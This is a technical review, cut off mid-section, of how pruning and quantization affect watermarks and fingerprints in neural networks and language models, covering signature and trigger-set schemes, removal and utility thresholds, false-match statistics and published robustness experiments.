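# Pruning and quantization as attacks on model watermarks

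## Model watermarks, pruning and quantization

A model watermark is information that the owner of a neural network puts into it so that they can later recognise a copy. The idea comes from digital media, where a publisher might hide an identifying pattern in a photograph or a song. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and training leaves a good deal of freedom in their exact values. The owner can therefore push some weights towards a secret pattern, or train the network to give a few odd responses, with little effect on its ordinary work.

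Pruning and quantization are common ways to make a finished network smaller. Pruning deletes weights, usually by setting them to zero, and quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Both alter the numbers that carry a watermark and can alter the network's behaviour. Compression that goes far enough also ruins the model, and the owner loses very little if the watermark disappears only then. The watermark has failed if it disappears while the model still works well.

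### Why owners mark models

Training a large model is expensive, but the result is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Training Meta's LLaMA occupied 2,048 graphics processors for 23 days, a figure cited in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains that owners can lose control of a model's files when private weights leak or when someone breaks the licence on openly released weights. In 2024, for example, the team behind Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model from which they had derived it, and withdrew it after public criticism.

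In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version" of an older Mistral model. It remained unclear what kind of watermark it was and whether Mistral used it to identify the file.

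Watermarks do not prevent model theft. In *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, Boenisch (2020) describes them as useful afterwards, when the owner finds a suspicious model and needs grounds to claim it.

### Four kinds of mark

The oldest kind of watermark is a *signature*, a string of bits in the weights that the owner reads with a secret key. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, using a matrix of random numbers with one row per bit as the key. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in the row and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For example, if three weights are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and the key's first row is 1, −1, 2, the products are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Their sum is 0.8, so the first bit is 1.

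The owner writes the signature during training by adding a penalty that grows when the sums have the wrong sign. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier this way. The classifier's test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% for the same network without a signature. The usual measure of damage to a signature is the bit error rate, the share of bits the owner reads back wrongly. Guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

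A *trigger set* marks the model's behaviour instead. The owner trains the model to answer a set of secret inputs in a chosen, unusual way, which many researchers call a "backdoor watermark". *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) used 100 abstract images with randomly chosen labels, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. Marked classifiers gave the planted label for all 100 images, while unmarked ones did so for 7% of them with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. Trigger accuracy is the share of trigger inputs that get the planted answer, and an unmarked model should score close to chance.

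The same method works for language models, using text. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces how image backdoors led to pairs of a secret prompt and a planted reply, which this report calls *trigger fingerprints*. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, each secret prompt is a jumble of characters from several scripts followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and the planted reply is ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog". Ten such prompts are enough when mixed with fifty ordinary instructions, which keep the model from producing nonsense. Training them into a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute on one processor. The fingerprint success rate is the language-model counterpart of trigger accuracy.

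*Text watermarks stored in weights* are instead meant to make everything the model writes recognisable. Normally, the provider's software adds a text watermark during generation by biasing the choice of each next word according to a secret pattern, and a statistical test can later detect the bias. Anyone who has the weights can run other software that leaves the bias out. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers of open models therefore need to build it into the weights.

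In one simple scheme, the owner draws a random number for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary and adds it to that token's score in the last layer. Tokens with positive numbers then appear slightly more often. To test a text, the owner averages the secret numbers of its tokens and checks whether the average is well above zero. This scheme is easy to defeat because popular models don't add such numbers to their scores, and a user can switch the addition off. GaussMark, a more general scheme, adds random noise to the model's existing weights. Another approach is distillation, in which the owner trains a model to imitate a watermarked one until it produces watermarked text by itself.

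Xu and colleagues classify all of these as text watermarks rather than model protection, because they are meant to trace text. They are still relevant here because compression changes the weights they depend on.

The owner inserts all four of these marks into the model. An *intrinsic fingerprint* is instead a measurement of the model's natural weights or activations (the values that pass between its layers), so the owner inserts nothing. Owners hope that a model's descendants will resemble it more than unrelated models do, but crude measurements fail to separate the two. *Instructional Fingerprinting* compared the weights of LLaMA 2 with those of other models of the same size. The average distance was 4.15 for Vicuna, a descendant, and 145 for Amber, an unrelated model, but 189 for Llemma, another descendant. A usable intrinsic fingerprint has to measure some property that further training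 changes less. The literature uses the word "fingerprint" loosely, and Xu and colleagues apply it to inserted marks as well as natural ones.

How an owner can check a mark depends on where it is stored. In *white-box verification*, the owner reads the suspect model's weights or internal activations. In *black-box verification*, the owner can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A signature requires white-box access. Trigger sets and trigger fingerprints need only queries, which Boenisch considers the more realistic case because a thief who sells access to a model rarely shows its weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) adds a mixed case in which marks appear in the activations only in response to particular inputs, so the owner needs both queries and internal access. In all these cases, the check produces a score, and the owner claims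 the model only if the score reaches a decision threshold set to keep false accusations rare.

### Pruning

The pruning rate, or sparsity, is the share of weights that pruning removes. *Unstructured pruning* sets individual weights to zero, so every weight matrix keeps its shape. *Structured pruning* removes whole rows, channels, attention heads or layers, which shrinks the matrices and lets ordinary hardware run the model faster. Some patterns fall in between, such as two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which some Nvidia chips can exploit.

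Removing whole structures lowers accuracy more than removing individual weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which tolerates 90% unstructured sparsity with good methods, while more than 50% structured sparsity is difficult even with extensive retraining.

The oldest rule for choosing which weights to remove is *magnitude pruning*, which zeroes those with the smallest absolute values. It works well on image classifiers but badly on large language models. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and that the model collapsed beyond 30%. Random pruning serves mostly as a comparison in experiments.

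Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to a few input features that are around 100 times larger than the rest in large language models. A small weight on a large input can therefore matter more than a large weight on a small one. Their method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input, measured on *calibration data*, a small sample of ordinary text. For example, if one weight is 0.2 with an input of size 10 and another is 0.5 with an input of size 1, magnitude pruning removes the first, whereas Wanda scores them 2 and 0.5 and removes the second.

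SparseGPT also uses calibration data but goes a step further. After it deletes a weight, it adjusts other weights in the same row so that the layer's output stays as close as possible to what it was. Sun and colleagues compared the methods at 50% sparsity:

| Method | Needs calibration data | Changes surviving weights | Accuracy, LLaMA-7B | Accuracy, LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | – | 60.0% | 67.0% |
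| Magnitude | No | No | 46.9% | 62.7% |
| SparseGPT | Yes | Yes | 54.9% | 66.3% |
| Wanda | Yes | No | 54.2% | 66.7% |

The accuracies are averages over seven language tasks, with no retraining after pruning. Pruning can remove half the weights of the larger model with almost no loss of accuracy, so it could do a lot of damage to a watermark while the model stays useful. The third column matters particularly for signatures, because magnitude pruning and Wanda leave the surviving weights exactly as they were, while SparseGPT changes many of them.

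Structured pruning usually needs *recovery training*, which is further training after pruning to recover lost accuracy. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combined structured pruning with distillation from a larger model to produce a compact Polish language model. A watermark in such a model would have to survive the new training as well as the pruning. Gloaguen and colleagues left structured pruning out of their tests for this reason.

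### Quantization

A weight usually takes up 16 or 32 bits when training ends. Quantization replaces it with one of a small set of values: 8 bits allow 256 values and 4 bits allow 16. In its plainest form, *round-to-nearest*, the permitted values are evenly spaced and each weight moves to the closest one. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write this as

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

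where N is the number of bits and Δ is the *quantization step*, the distance between neighbouring values. Conventions differ a little. The uniform scheme in *LoftQ* (2023) spreads the values from the smallest weight to the largest, which makes the step (max − min) / (2^N − 1). If the weights run from −0.4 to 0.4, the step is 0.8/15, or about 0.053, at 4 bits and 0.8/255, or about 0.003, at 8 bits. A weight of 0.13 becomes roughly 0.133 at 4 bits and 0.1302 at 8 bits. (The formula from Lin and colleagues gives a 4-bit step of 0.05 for the same weights.) On the *LoftQ* grid no weight moves by more than half a step.

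Quantization software often computes a separate step size for each small block of weights, so one unusually large weight coarsens the grid only within its block, not across the entire matrix.

Four names recur in the experiments, and they differ in more than the number of bits.

- **INT8** stores weights as 8-bit integers on an even grid. Simple rounding works well at this precision. One popular version, LLM.int8(), keeps the few dimensions with extreme activations at higher precision.
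- **NF4**, which *QLoRA* (2023) introduced, uses 4 bits and an uneven grid. Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so NF4 places its 16 values close together there and further apart towards the ends. Each value then receives about the same number of weights. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives the usual block size as 64 weights.
- **GPTQ** rounds weights in sequence and, after each rounding, shifts the weights still waiting their turn to cancel the error in the layer's output. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, brought models of about 175 billion weights down to 3 or 4 bits in some four hours on one processor, with little loss of quality.
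- **AWQ** protects the most important weights before it rounds anything. Lin and colleagues found that between 0.1% and 1% of weights matter far more than the rest, and that the size of the activations identifies them. AWQ multiplies those weights by a factor and divides their inputs by the same factor. The layer computes the same result as before, but the rounding error on the important weights shrinks.

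The gain from AWQ's scaling can be large. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a model with 6.7 billion weights. Simple rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the most important 1% of channels before rounding lowered it to 11.92.

All of these are *post-training* methods, which start from a finished model and need no full retraining. Gloaguen and colleagues separate those that fix the grid in advance, such as LLM.int8() and NF4, from those that optimise the rounding for a particular model, such as GPTQ and AWQ. For watermarks, the calibration data may matter more. GPTQ and AWQ, like Wanda and SparseGPT, are designed to preserve a model's behaviour on ordinary text. The person running them does not have the owner's secret prompts, so the procedure is not designed to preserve the planted replies.

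### Thieves and ordinary users

In the standard threat model, an attacker has the weights but not the secret key, and wants a working model. The attacker may know or guess which watermarking scheme the owner used, and Adi and colleagues require a watermark to withstand someone who knows the algorithm. The attacker cannot check whether an attempt to remove the watermark has succeeded, because that requires the key.

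An attack on a watermark must leave the model working, which rules out trivial attacks. Adi and colleagues observe that setting every weight to zero removes any watermark but also destroys the model. *EmbTracker* (2026), which proposes a watermark for language models that several parties train together, applies the same reasoning to its pruning tests. The tests stop at 60% pruning because beyond that rate the model performs worse than it did before training and is no longer worth protecting.

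Boenisch lists many other ways to remove a watermark, including fine-tuning (further training on new data) and distillation. Many published attacks assume that the thief has a lot of training data. Boenisch doubts this, since someone with enough data to train a good model has less reason to steal one. The objection mostly doesn't apply to compression, which is one of the easiest attacks for a thief to try. Magnitude pruning and simple rounding need no data, and Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda on 128 passages of public text.

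Most people, though, compress a model to fit it on their hardware, not to hide a theft. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the 192 gigabytes of memory on a recent high-end processor. At 4 bits, the same weights would need about 88 gigabytes. People also routinely share modified models. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads.

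In 2017, Uchida and colleagues named two threats to a watermark, fine-tuning and model compression. They likened model compression to lossy image compression, which saves space by discarding detail and can damage a hidden mark. They noted that compression might act as an attack whether or not anyone intended it. Li and colleagues call a watermark *robust* if it survives the processing that comes with normal use, and *secure* if it also survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

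A watermark should at least survive ordinary use. Someone who converts a model to 4 bits with default settings usually isn't trying to remove the mark, but if that conversion makes the mark fail, it will fail in every copy converted the same way. A deliberate attacker has more options. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) considers an adversary who quantizes a model to erase a mark in its weights, using simple rounding or a more advanced method. An attacker can also prune more weights until quality starts to suffer, or combine pruning with quantization. Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-175B and stored the rest in 4 bits, with a negligible loss in its ability to predict text.

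## When a watermark counts as removed

Compression has removed a watermark only if the same compressed copy scores below the watermark's decision threshold and is still worth using. A drop in trigger accuracy or a few wrong signature bits does not establish either condition. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared eleven watermarks for image classifiers in *SoK* and found that many papers proposing a watermark give no method for setting this threshold, so readers of those papers cannot tell whether a weakened mark would still support an ownership claim.

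A weakened watermark can still be strong evidence of ownership. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its own trigger-set watermark against 17 attacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, trigger accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 34%. That is still far above the roughly 1% of planted labels that an unmarked model would match if it spread its guesses evenly.

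A mark can also disappear along with the model's usefulness. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) tried to write a second signature over the first in an image classifier. At a high learning rate, which makes each training adjustment larger, only 60.5% of the original bits could be read correctly, but the classifier's accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 71.0% at a lower rate. They counted the attack as a failure because it had ruined the model.

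### Removal and utility thresholds

The *removal threshold* is the degree of compression at which the mark drops below its decision threshold. The *utility threshold* is the degree at which the model stops being worth using. If the model becomes useless at 60% pruning and the mark fails only at 70%, pruning does not help a thief. If the mark fails at 50% instead, anyone who prunes between 50% and 60% gets a working model without a readable mark.

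Both thresholds depend on the compression method. Even if magnitude pruning makes a language model unusable before removing its watermark, Wanda might remove the watermark while the model is still usable, because it does less damage to the model at the same sparsity.

If an experiment stops at 40% pruning with the watermark and the model both intact, it shows only that the thresholds for removing the watermark and for damaging the model are higher than 40%. Quantization has few settings, so a test may show that a watermark survives at 8 bits and fails at 4 without locating the threshold more precisely.

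### The chance of a false match

The removal threshold also depends on how strict the decision threshold is, and that depends on how often an unmarked model would pass by luck. For a signature, the simplest assumption is that each bit read from an unmarked model is an independent coin flip. The probability of reading an n-bit signature with at most k errors is then

P = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2^n

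where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong. For 256 bits and 2 errors, the sum is 1 + 256 + 32,640 = 32,897, and 2^256 is about 1.2 × 10^77. The probability of a chance match is about 3 in 10^73, so two wrong bits hardly weaken the owner's claim.

By the same formula, a 256-bit signature can have up to 89 wrong bits, or about 35%, and still match if the owner accepts a false-match rate of one in a million. Yao and colleagues chose a stricter threshold of 88.28% correct bits, which allows only 30 errors and puts the chance of a false match below 1 in 2^128. The signature in their overwritten classifier has about 101 wrong bits, so it fails both thresholds. It would pass if the owner accepted a 5% false-match rate, which requires only 142 correct bits.

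Longer signatures tolerate a larger share of errors. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a 100-bit signature can have 26% of its bits wrong, compared with 35% for a 256-bit signature. But Li and colleagues explain that a longer signature conflicts with both the model's performance and the mark's robustness, so owners cannot add bits freely.

For a trigger set, the chance of matching one planted label is 1/c, where c is the number of classes. In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon (2022) calculated that with ten classes and a false-match rate of about one in a million, an owner needs trigger accuracy above 38% with 40 triggers, 32% with 64 and 25% with 128. A mark with 128 triggers can therefore lose well over half of its planted labels and still identify the model.

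### When the coin-flip assumption fails

The assumption fits the signature of Uchida and colleagues well if the owner draws the key at random without first looking at the suspect model. Each row of the key is then as likely to give a positive sum as a negative one, whatever the model's weights are. An accuser who sees the model first can choose a key to fit it. Yao and colleagues did this by inventing a false signature and adjusting the key until all the bits matched, without changing the model. To prevent such forgery, they compute the signature from the key with a cryptographic hash function, so any change to the key scrambles the signature. Forged signatures then matched about 49% of the bits, close to chance.

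With trigger sets, the calculation works if the planted labels are random and independent of an unmarked model's predictions. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested this on classifiers that represent inputs as very long vectors. With 50 triggers and ten classes, the expected share of unrelated keys with at least 11 matches was 0.935%. In 36,000 trials per data set, the observed rates were 0.925% for handwritten digits and 0.966% for pictures of clothing.

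Unmarked models do not always spread their answers evenly across classes, though. Choi and colleagues fed ten million random inputs to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The classifier put more than 99% of the inputs in one class and none in five of the others. If an owner gives the same planted label to many noise-like triggers, an unmarked model might assign that label to nearly all of them or nearly none.

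This skew can make their threshold too low. They calculate that 14 matches out of 100 are enough on CIFAR-10 for a false-match rate below one in ten million. Their formula assumes an average of 10 matches, which is right if each class appears about ten times among the planted labels. But if the labels are random, the class the unmarked model favours will appear at least 14 times in about 12% of label sets, and the unmarked model would usually pass on those sets.

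Signature bits can be biased too, particularly when a trained network reads them. *ActiveMark* (2025), a watermark for large image models, therefore replaces the 50% chance of a matching bit with a general probability r. The false-match rate becomes

P = Σ C(n,j) (1 − r)^j r^(n−j), summed over j = 0 to k errors.

If a modest bias raises r from 0.5 to 0.6, the false-match rate at the threshold of 89 errors in 256 bits rises from below one in a million to about 5%. The formula still assumes that the bits are independent, and correlated bits can raise the rate further.

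The error can be large for watermarks hidden in images. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) tested several watermark readers on unmarked photographs. With a signature chosen to exploit the readers' biases, about 1 in 100 photographs were wrongly identified as watermarked, when the test should have misidentified only one in a million. A statistical correction that removed the biases and correlations brought the rates back to their expected levels.

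None of these calculations covers an accuser who prepares evidence dishonestly, and a low false-match rate for random keys does not protect against one. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) considers accusers who try to claim independently trained models, even ones their owners have registered with a timestamp. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which a developer registers a fingerprint designed to match other people's later models.

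### Testing eleven watermarks

Owners can avoid the coin-flip assumption by measuring how real unmarked models score. Lukas and colleagues did this in 2021 for eleven watermarks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each watermark, they generated 100 random keys with 100 bits or triggers each and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They fitted a normal distribution to the number of matches and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would pass 5% of the time.

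The table compares some of their thresholds with the thresholds that 100 independent guesses would give under the same normal curve. Noise is a trigger set of photographs overlaid with a secret noise pattern, all given the same planted label. Blackmarks reads its bits from how a model classifies specially altered images.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10, independent guesses | CIFAR-10, measured | ImageNet, independent guesses | ImageNet, measured |
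|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida's signature | 58% | 58.0% | 58% | 58.2% |
| Adi's trigger set | 15% | 15.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Noise | 15% | 48.7% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Blackmarks | 58% | 62.3% | 58% | 80.7% |

The calculation works for the first two marks but not the others. On CIFAR-10, a Noise mark with 45% trigger accuracy would look half intact but fall below its threshold. On ImageNet, an unmarked model can match 80% of the bits in a Blackmarks watermark, probably because the altered images cause similar errors in many models.

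The normal curve is a poor fit when matches are rare. On ImageNet, one match out of 100 passes the threshold for Adi's trigger set. A model guessing evenly among 1,000 classes would get at least one match 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the intended rate.

Since a score of 50% is a failure for one mark and a clear success for another, Lukas and colleagues rescaled each score x using its threshold θ:

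S(x) = max(0, (0.5x + 0.5 − θ) / (1 − θ))

Rescaling maps a score at the threshold to 0.5 and leaves a perfect score at 1. On CIFAR-10, a signature with 79% of its bits correct and an Adi trigger set with 57.5% accuracy both rescale to about 0.75. An Adi mark with no surviving triggers still scores 0.41, so a rescaled score just below 0.5 can mean that none of the watermark is left.

An attack succeeded if the mark fell below its threshold and the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. The marked models' initial accuracy was about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet. The owner and attacker could each choose among several settings, and the comparison used the pair of settings where neither would gain by switching. Attackers who modified the model had a third of the training data.

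None of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each watermark lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, the drop was at most two points for ten watermarks and three for the other. The most effective attacks trained a new model to imitate the watermarked one. One of these, transfer learning, starts from a model built for another task. It removed every watermark on CIFAR-10 and, when combined with a technique that softens the training labels, removed all eleven on both data sets. It took 23 hours and cost about $10 on ImageNet, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch.

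The study also included three forms of compression:

- **Random weight pruning** deleted between 10% and 95% of the weights in each layer.
- **Fine-pruning**, which removes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate, deleted between 80% and 95%. Ten further rounds of training followed on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet.
- **Weight quantization** reduced the weights to 4 or 5 bits, followed by one round of training.

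None of the three methods removed Uchida's signature under the two-part criterion. The only modification of the model that did was an attack designed for that kind of mark, which shifted the weights to disturb the signature and then retrained the model to recover its accuracy. On ImageNet, no modification of the model, including these three, removed the trigger set designed by Jia and colleagues, which ties the triggers closely to ordinary training images.

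The paper's summary table leaves out all three for the other marks. The research group lists interactive graphics with the full results on CrySP's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* page. Choi and colleagues later tested random pruning and quantization on five trigger-set marks, including Adi's and Noise. Neither method removed any of them on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Because the 5% threshold is lenient, successful attacks are more convincing than failed ones. A mark that falls below it would also fail a stricter test, but one that stays above it might be too weak to support a real accusation. A 100-bit signature with 65 correct bits counts as intact in this study, but an owner who wanted a false-match rate of one in a million would need 74. An attack can fail either because the mark survived or because the model lost too much accuracy. Random pruning at 95% may well erase a mark, but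 this doesn't count as removal if the classifier no longer works.

### Measuring whether a model is still useful

The five-point limit is a convention. Choi and colleagues instead required the attacked model to keep at least 90% of its original accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 classifier started at 91.5%, so it could lose about nine points. An attack that removed the watermark and lowered accuracy by seven points would count as successful under their rule but not under the five-point limit.

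The right limit also depends on the task. Kallas and Furon considered accuracy of 80% or less unacceptable for recognising handwritten digits, where their models normally scored about 99%, but their undamaged CIFAR-10 classifiers scored about 83%.

A model can be seriously damaged with little change in its average accuracy. Lukas and colleagues noticed that some models forgot an entire class while learning their watermark. On ImageNet, this lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, because each class makes up a thousandth of the test set. Compression that stayed within a five-point limit could in principle make a model forget fifty classes. Lukas and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of each class separately.

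Perplexity has a similar weakness as a measure of language models. It is calculated from the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token in a test text, so damage to a rarely used skill has little effect on it. Suppose 1% of the tokens depend on arithmetic, and compression cuts the probability the model gives those tokens to a tenth. Perplexity rises by only about 2.3%, for example from 10 to 10.23, although the model can no longer do arithmetic reliably. If a watermark disappears at that point, someone judging by perplexity alone would conclude that the attacker has a working model, even though it would be useless for arithmetic.

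## Magnitude pruning of signatures written into weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. These weights add little to the sums from which an owner reads a signature, so deleting them is a poor way to erase the signature. In most published tests, the signature is still readable when the model has lost much of its accuracy. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the best-known experiment did not measure accuracy after pruning, and many later ones deleted weights at random instead of smallest-first.

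### Writing and reading the signature

Uchida and colleagues' 2017 scheme marks one convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that each respond to a particular pattern. In their main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each, or 36,864 in total.

The owner first averages the filters position by position, which leaves 576 numbers. Anyone can shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing what the network computes, but shuffling doesn't affect the averages, so the owner can still read the signature.

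The owner then applies the secret key X to these averages, w. The key's entries are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sum for bit j is:

z_j = Σ_i X_ji w_i

A sum of zero or more gives a 1. With the penalty that writes the signature, the training loss becomes:

E = E₀ + λ E_R

E_R = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], with y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_j))

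Here E₀ is the ordinary training loss, b_j is the bit the owner wants, and λ, which is 0.01 in these experiments, sets the strength of the penalty E_R. The penalty is cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers. A bit that should be 1 adds about 5 to E_R when its sum is −5, 0.69 when the sum is 0, and 0.007 when the sum is 5.

Training keeps pushing a sum in the right direction even after its sign is correct, because the penalty never quite reaches zero. The penalty left in the finished network was only 0.000476, so a typical sum was on the correct side of zero by at least about 7. Each training step also moves every average a little, in proportion to its key numbers. No single weight has to change much, and every weight in the layer ends up holding a small part of every bit.

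### Why small weights matter so little

Suppose a layer has only four weights, 0.5, −0.3, 0.05 and −0.02, and one row of the key is 1, −1, −1, 1. Multiplying each weight by its key entry and adding the results gives 0.73, which is positive, so the bit is 1. Deleting the two weights smallest in magnitude changes the sum to 0.80 and leaves the bit at 1. The bit would flip if the two largest were deleted instead, because the sum would be −0.07.

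In a real layer, deleting a set of weights changes each sum by the total of those weights times their key numbers. If the key numbers are random with variance 1, the typical size of that change is the square root of the total squared weight deleted. Large weights hold most of the squared weight. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and pruning deletes a share p of them by removing everything within t standard deviations of zero, the share of squared weight it removes is

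p − 2tφ(t)

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. For the smaller half of the weights, t is about 0.67 and the formula gives 0.50 − 0.43, or 7%. The table compares three orders of deletion.

| Share of weights deleted | Squared weight removed, smallest first | Squared weight removed, at random | Squared weight removed, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 50% | 93% |
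| 65% | 17% | 65% | 98% |
| 80% | 35% | 80% | 99.6% |

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, so it removes the least total squared weight for a given number of deletions. It is therefore the least damaging form of weight deletion for a signature written into the weights.

The calculation simplifies the real scheme, which averages the filters before it applies the key. Pruning small weights is not the same as deleting small averages, because pruning acts on the 36,864 individual weights and large weights that nearly cancel can have an average close to zero. The percentages still apply to the real scheme if the 64 weights at each position follow a normal distribution whose mean the mark has shifted slightly away from zero. Magnitude pruning then reduces that shift, on average, by the share of the sum of squared weights that it removes. At 65% pruning, the averages keep about 83% of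 the mark, compared with 35% under random deletion.

Uniform shrinking cannot flip a bit, because a sum keeps its sign when every part of it shrinks by the same factor. Bits flip when some positions happen to lose more than others. Averaging over 64 filters reduces these random differences to about an eighth of their size for single weights. This helps explain why even random deletion, which removes far more of the mark, often leaves the signature readable.

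### The 2017 experiment

Uchida and colleagues tested pruning on their 256-bit signature in a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They deleted weights from the marked layer only, starting with the smallest. All 256 bits were still correct with 65% of the weights deleted, and only 2 were wrong at 80%, few enough for an error-correcting code to repair.

They also compared smallest-first deletion with random and largest-first deletion, measuring damage by the penalty E_R. The penalty rose most slowly with smallest-first deletion, as the squared-weight calculation predicts. Even at 95% deletion, many of the sums were still well above zero, and the authors suggested that an owner could use this pattern to detect the mark without reading every bit correctly.

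The paper does not report the classifier's accuracy after pruning, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier still worked. The paper bases its argument on pruning rates that other researchers had published for other networks, which were between 16% and 65% for the convolutional layers of AlexNet and between 42% and 78% for those of VGGNet. The signature survived 65% pruning intact and 80% pruning almost intact, so it seemed safe at any rate people would use in practice.

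One weakness of that comparison is that the researchers who achieved those rates retrained their networks after pruning, while Uchida and colleagues did not. Without retraining, their classifier may have become useless well before 80%. Retraining might have restored it, but would also have changed the surviving weights and might have erased more bits of the signature. A separate test suggests that this risk is small, because further training on CIFAR-10 without pruning caused no bit errors. Uchida and colleagues did not test pruning and retraining together.

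The accuracy matters because a layer with every weight deleted would still give a perfect signature, although the network could no longer classify anything. The 256 bits were all ones, and the reading rule counts a sum of exactly zero as a one.

*Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018) extended the work and repeated the pruning result, again without reporting the classifier's accuracy. It did report accuracy for distillation, another way to compress models, in which a new network is trained to imitate the marked one. The new network had a test error of 8.40%, compared with 8.05% for the original, and 54% of its signature bits were wrong. The signature could not carry over because the new network started from random weights. Pruning damages a signature much less because it keeps the original weights that it doesn't delete.

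### When accuracy is measured too

In their survey, Li and colleagues supply some of the missing accuracy figures. They report tests of the same signature in the same type of network, but with weights deleted at random from the marked layer. None of the five cases had any bit errors.

| Weights in the marked layer | Signature bits | Weights deleted | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
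| 36,864 | 256 | 10% | 7.97% | 10.23% |
| 147,456 | 256 | 10% | 7.98% | 8.49% |
| 147,456 | 512 | 10% | 8.22% | 8.80% |
| 589,824 | 256 | 20% | 7.75% | 8.73% |
| 589,824 | 4,096 | 10% | 8.60% | 9.69% |

The first row most closely matches the 2017 experiment. Randomly deleting a tenth of one layer's weights raised the number of misclassified images by more than a quarter and did not visibly damage the signature. These figures don't apply directly to magnitude pruning, which does less damage to both the classifier and the mark. They do show that an attacker who deletes weights at random loses accuracy long before weakening the signature.

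*Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested random deletion at higher rates, with 256 bits embedded in the largest of these layers. Deleting 30% of the weights already raised the test error considerably, but Uchida's signature had no errors even at 70%. The paper's own scheme, which can store more bits, began to make errors at 70%.

The difference probably comes from how the two schemes convert a sum into a bit. Uchida's scheme uses only the sign of the sum. The newer scheme divides the number line into narrow intervals that alternately represent 0 and 1, so a sum that shrinks can cross into a neighbouring interval without changing sign. The authors nevertheless considered the two schemes equally robust in practice, because the classifier's performance had already degraded badly by the time the difference appeared.

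### Spreading a signature and concentrating it

More recent tests support the idea that a signature survives pruning because many weights share each bit. Yao and colleagues compared four schemes, including Uchida's original and their own NeuralMark. NeuralMark hashes the key to produce a signature, then uses that signature to choose which weights will carry it. It selects the weights that line up with a 1 in the signature, repeats this several times, averages the remaining weights in groups, and applies the key to the averages.

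Of the other two schemes, VoteMark adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. GreedyMark uses no secret key and writes the signature into weights it ranks as important to the model.

Yao and colleagues deleted random weights from the marked layer of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18. NeuralMark kept nearly all its bits, and Uchida's scheme and VoteMark also held up well. GreedyMark was noticeably weaker. They suggest that GreedyMark relies on a few important weights, so losing some of them does more damage than losing the same number from a signature spread across the layer.

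This result may not hold for magnitude pruning, which the test did not use. If the weights that GreedyMark selects are also large, deleting the smallest weights first would remove them last, and the scheme could do better than it did here. Its weakness is clearest against an attacker who chooses which weights to delete by some other rule.

In a second comparison, Yao and colleagues isolated the effect of averaging by running NeuralMark with and without that step on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where such classifiers normally reach about 76% accuracy. They again deleted weights at random.

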